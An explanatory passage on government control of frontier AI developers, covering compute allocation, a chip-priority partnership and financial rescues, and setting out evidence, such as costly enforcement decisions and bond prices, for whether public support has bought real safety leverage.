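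Researchers who study state control of AI mostly expect governments to stop short of full ownership. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), governments have historically sought control over the strategic uses of a technology, not ownership of the science behind it. For example, the US government runs classified networks separate from the public internet, and it shaped the private space industry by licensing launches and being the main early customer.

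A government could also control who gets computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a national project might use so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train the most advanced models. This would have much the same effect as nationalization, although the companies would stay privately owned.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gentler plan, in which a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments would get most advanced chips first. Private developers could join it or build smaller models on their own. The plan is meant to reduce the pressure to cut corners in a race, but it might also reduce the number of leading projects from about four to one, and it would be more bureaucratic than the market.

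A rescue would be a poor way for the government to gain control over AI developers. If it bought 10% of the country's AI computing from bankrupt companies, developers could still train their models on the other 90%. To control them, the government would need power over the sale of new chips, which Congress could grant without a rescue.

It is still uncertain how well any of these designs would work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists basic questions that still need research, including which lessons from past nationalizations apply to AI and how a government would stop projects that refused to comply.

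### How to tell whether support has bought control

A developer that behaves well after it receives public support might have done so anyway. For example, the six companies in the accord should all have safety teams and outside auditors by February 2027. If one of them later received a guarantee, its use of an auditor would not be evidence that the guarantee had changed anything.

Better evidence would come from decisions that cost somebody money:

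- A supported developer delays a profitable model after failing a government test, while similar developers without support release theirs on time.
- Officials collect a large fine from a developer even though this makes a default on guaranteed debt more likely.
- A developer gives testers access that it had refused before it needed money, and the access continues after it has repaid its loan.
- The government blocks a sale or product that would have raised the value of its own shares.

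Repeated waivers would suggest that public money had not given the government more control, as would a supported developer escaping a penalty that its competitors had to pay. It would also be a bad sign if officials mainly used their influence to remove safety limits or win favors for the party in power, because taxpayers would then have paid for control that was not used for safety.

Bond prices could provide an early warning that investors don't expect the government to enforce a safety condition. Suppose a developer with both guaranteed and ordinary debt openly breaks such a condition. If investors expected enforcement, they would probably demand more interest on the ordinary debt, because a fine would leave less money to repay it. If the interest rate hardly moved, they might think the fine was too small to matter or expect the government to waive it. An auditor could tell these two explanations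 apart by comparing the fine in the contract with the developer's cash.
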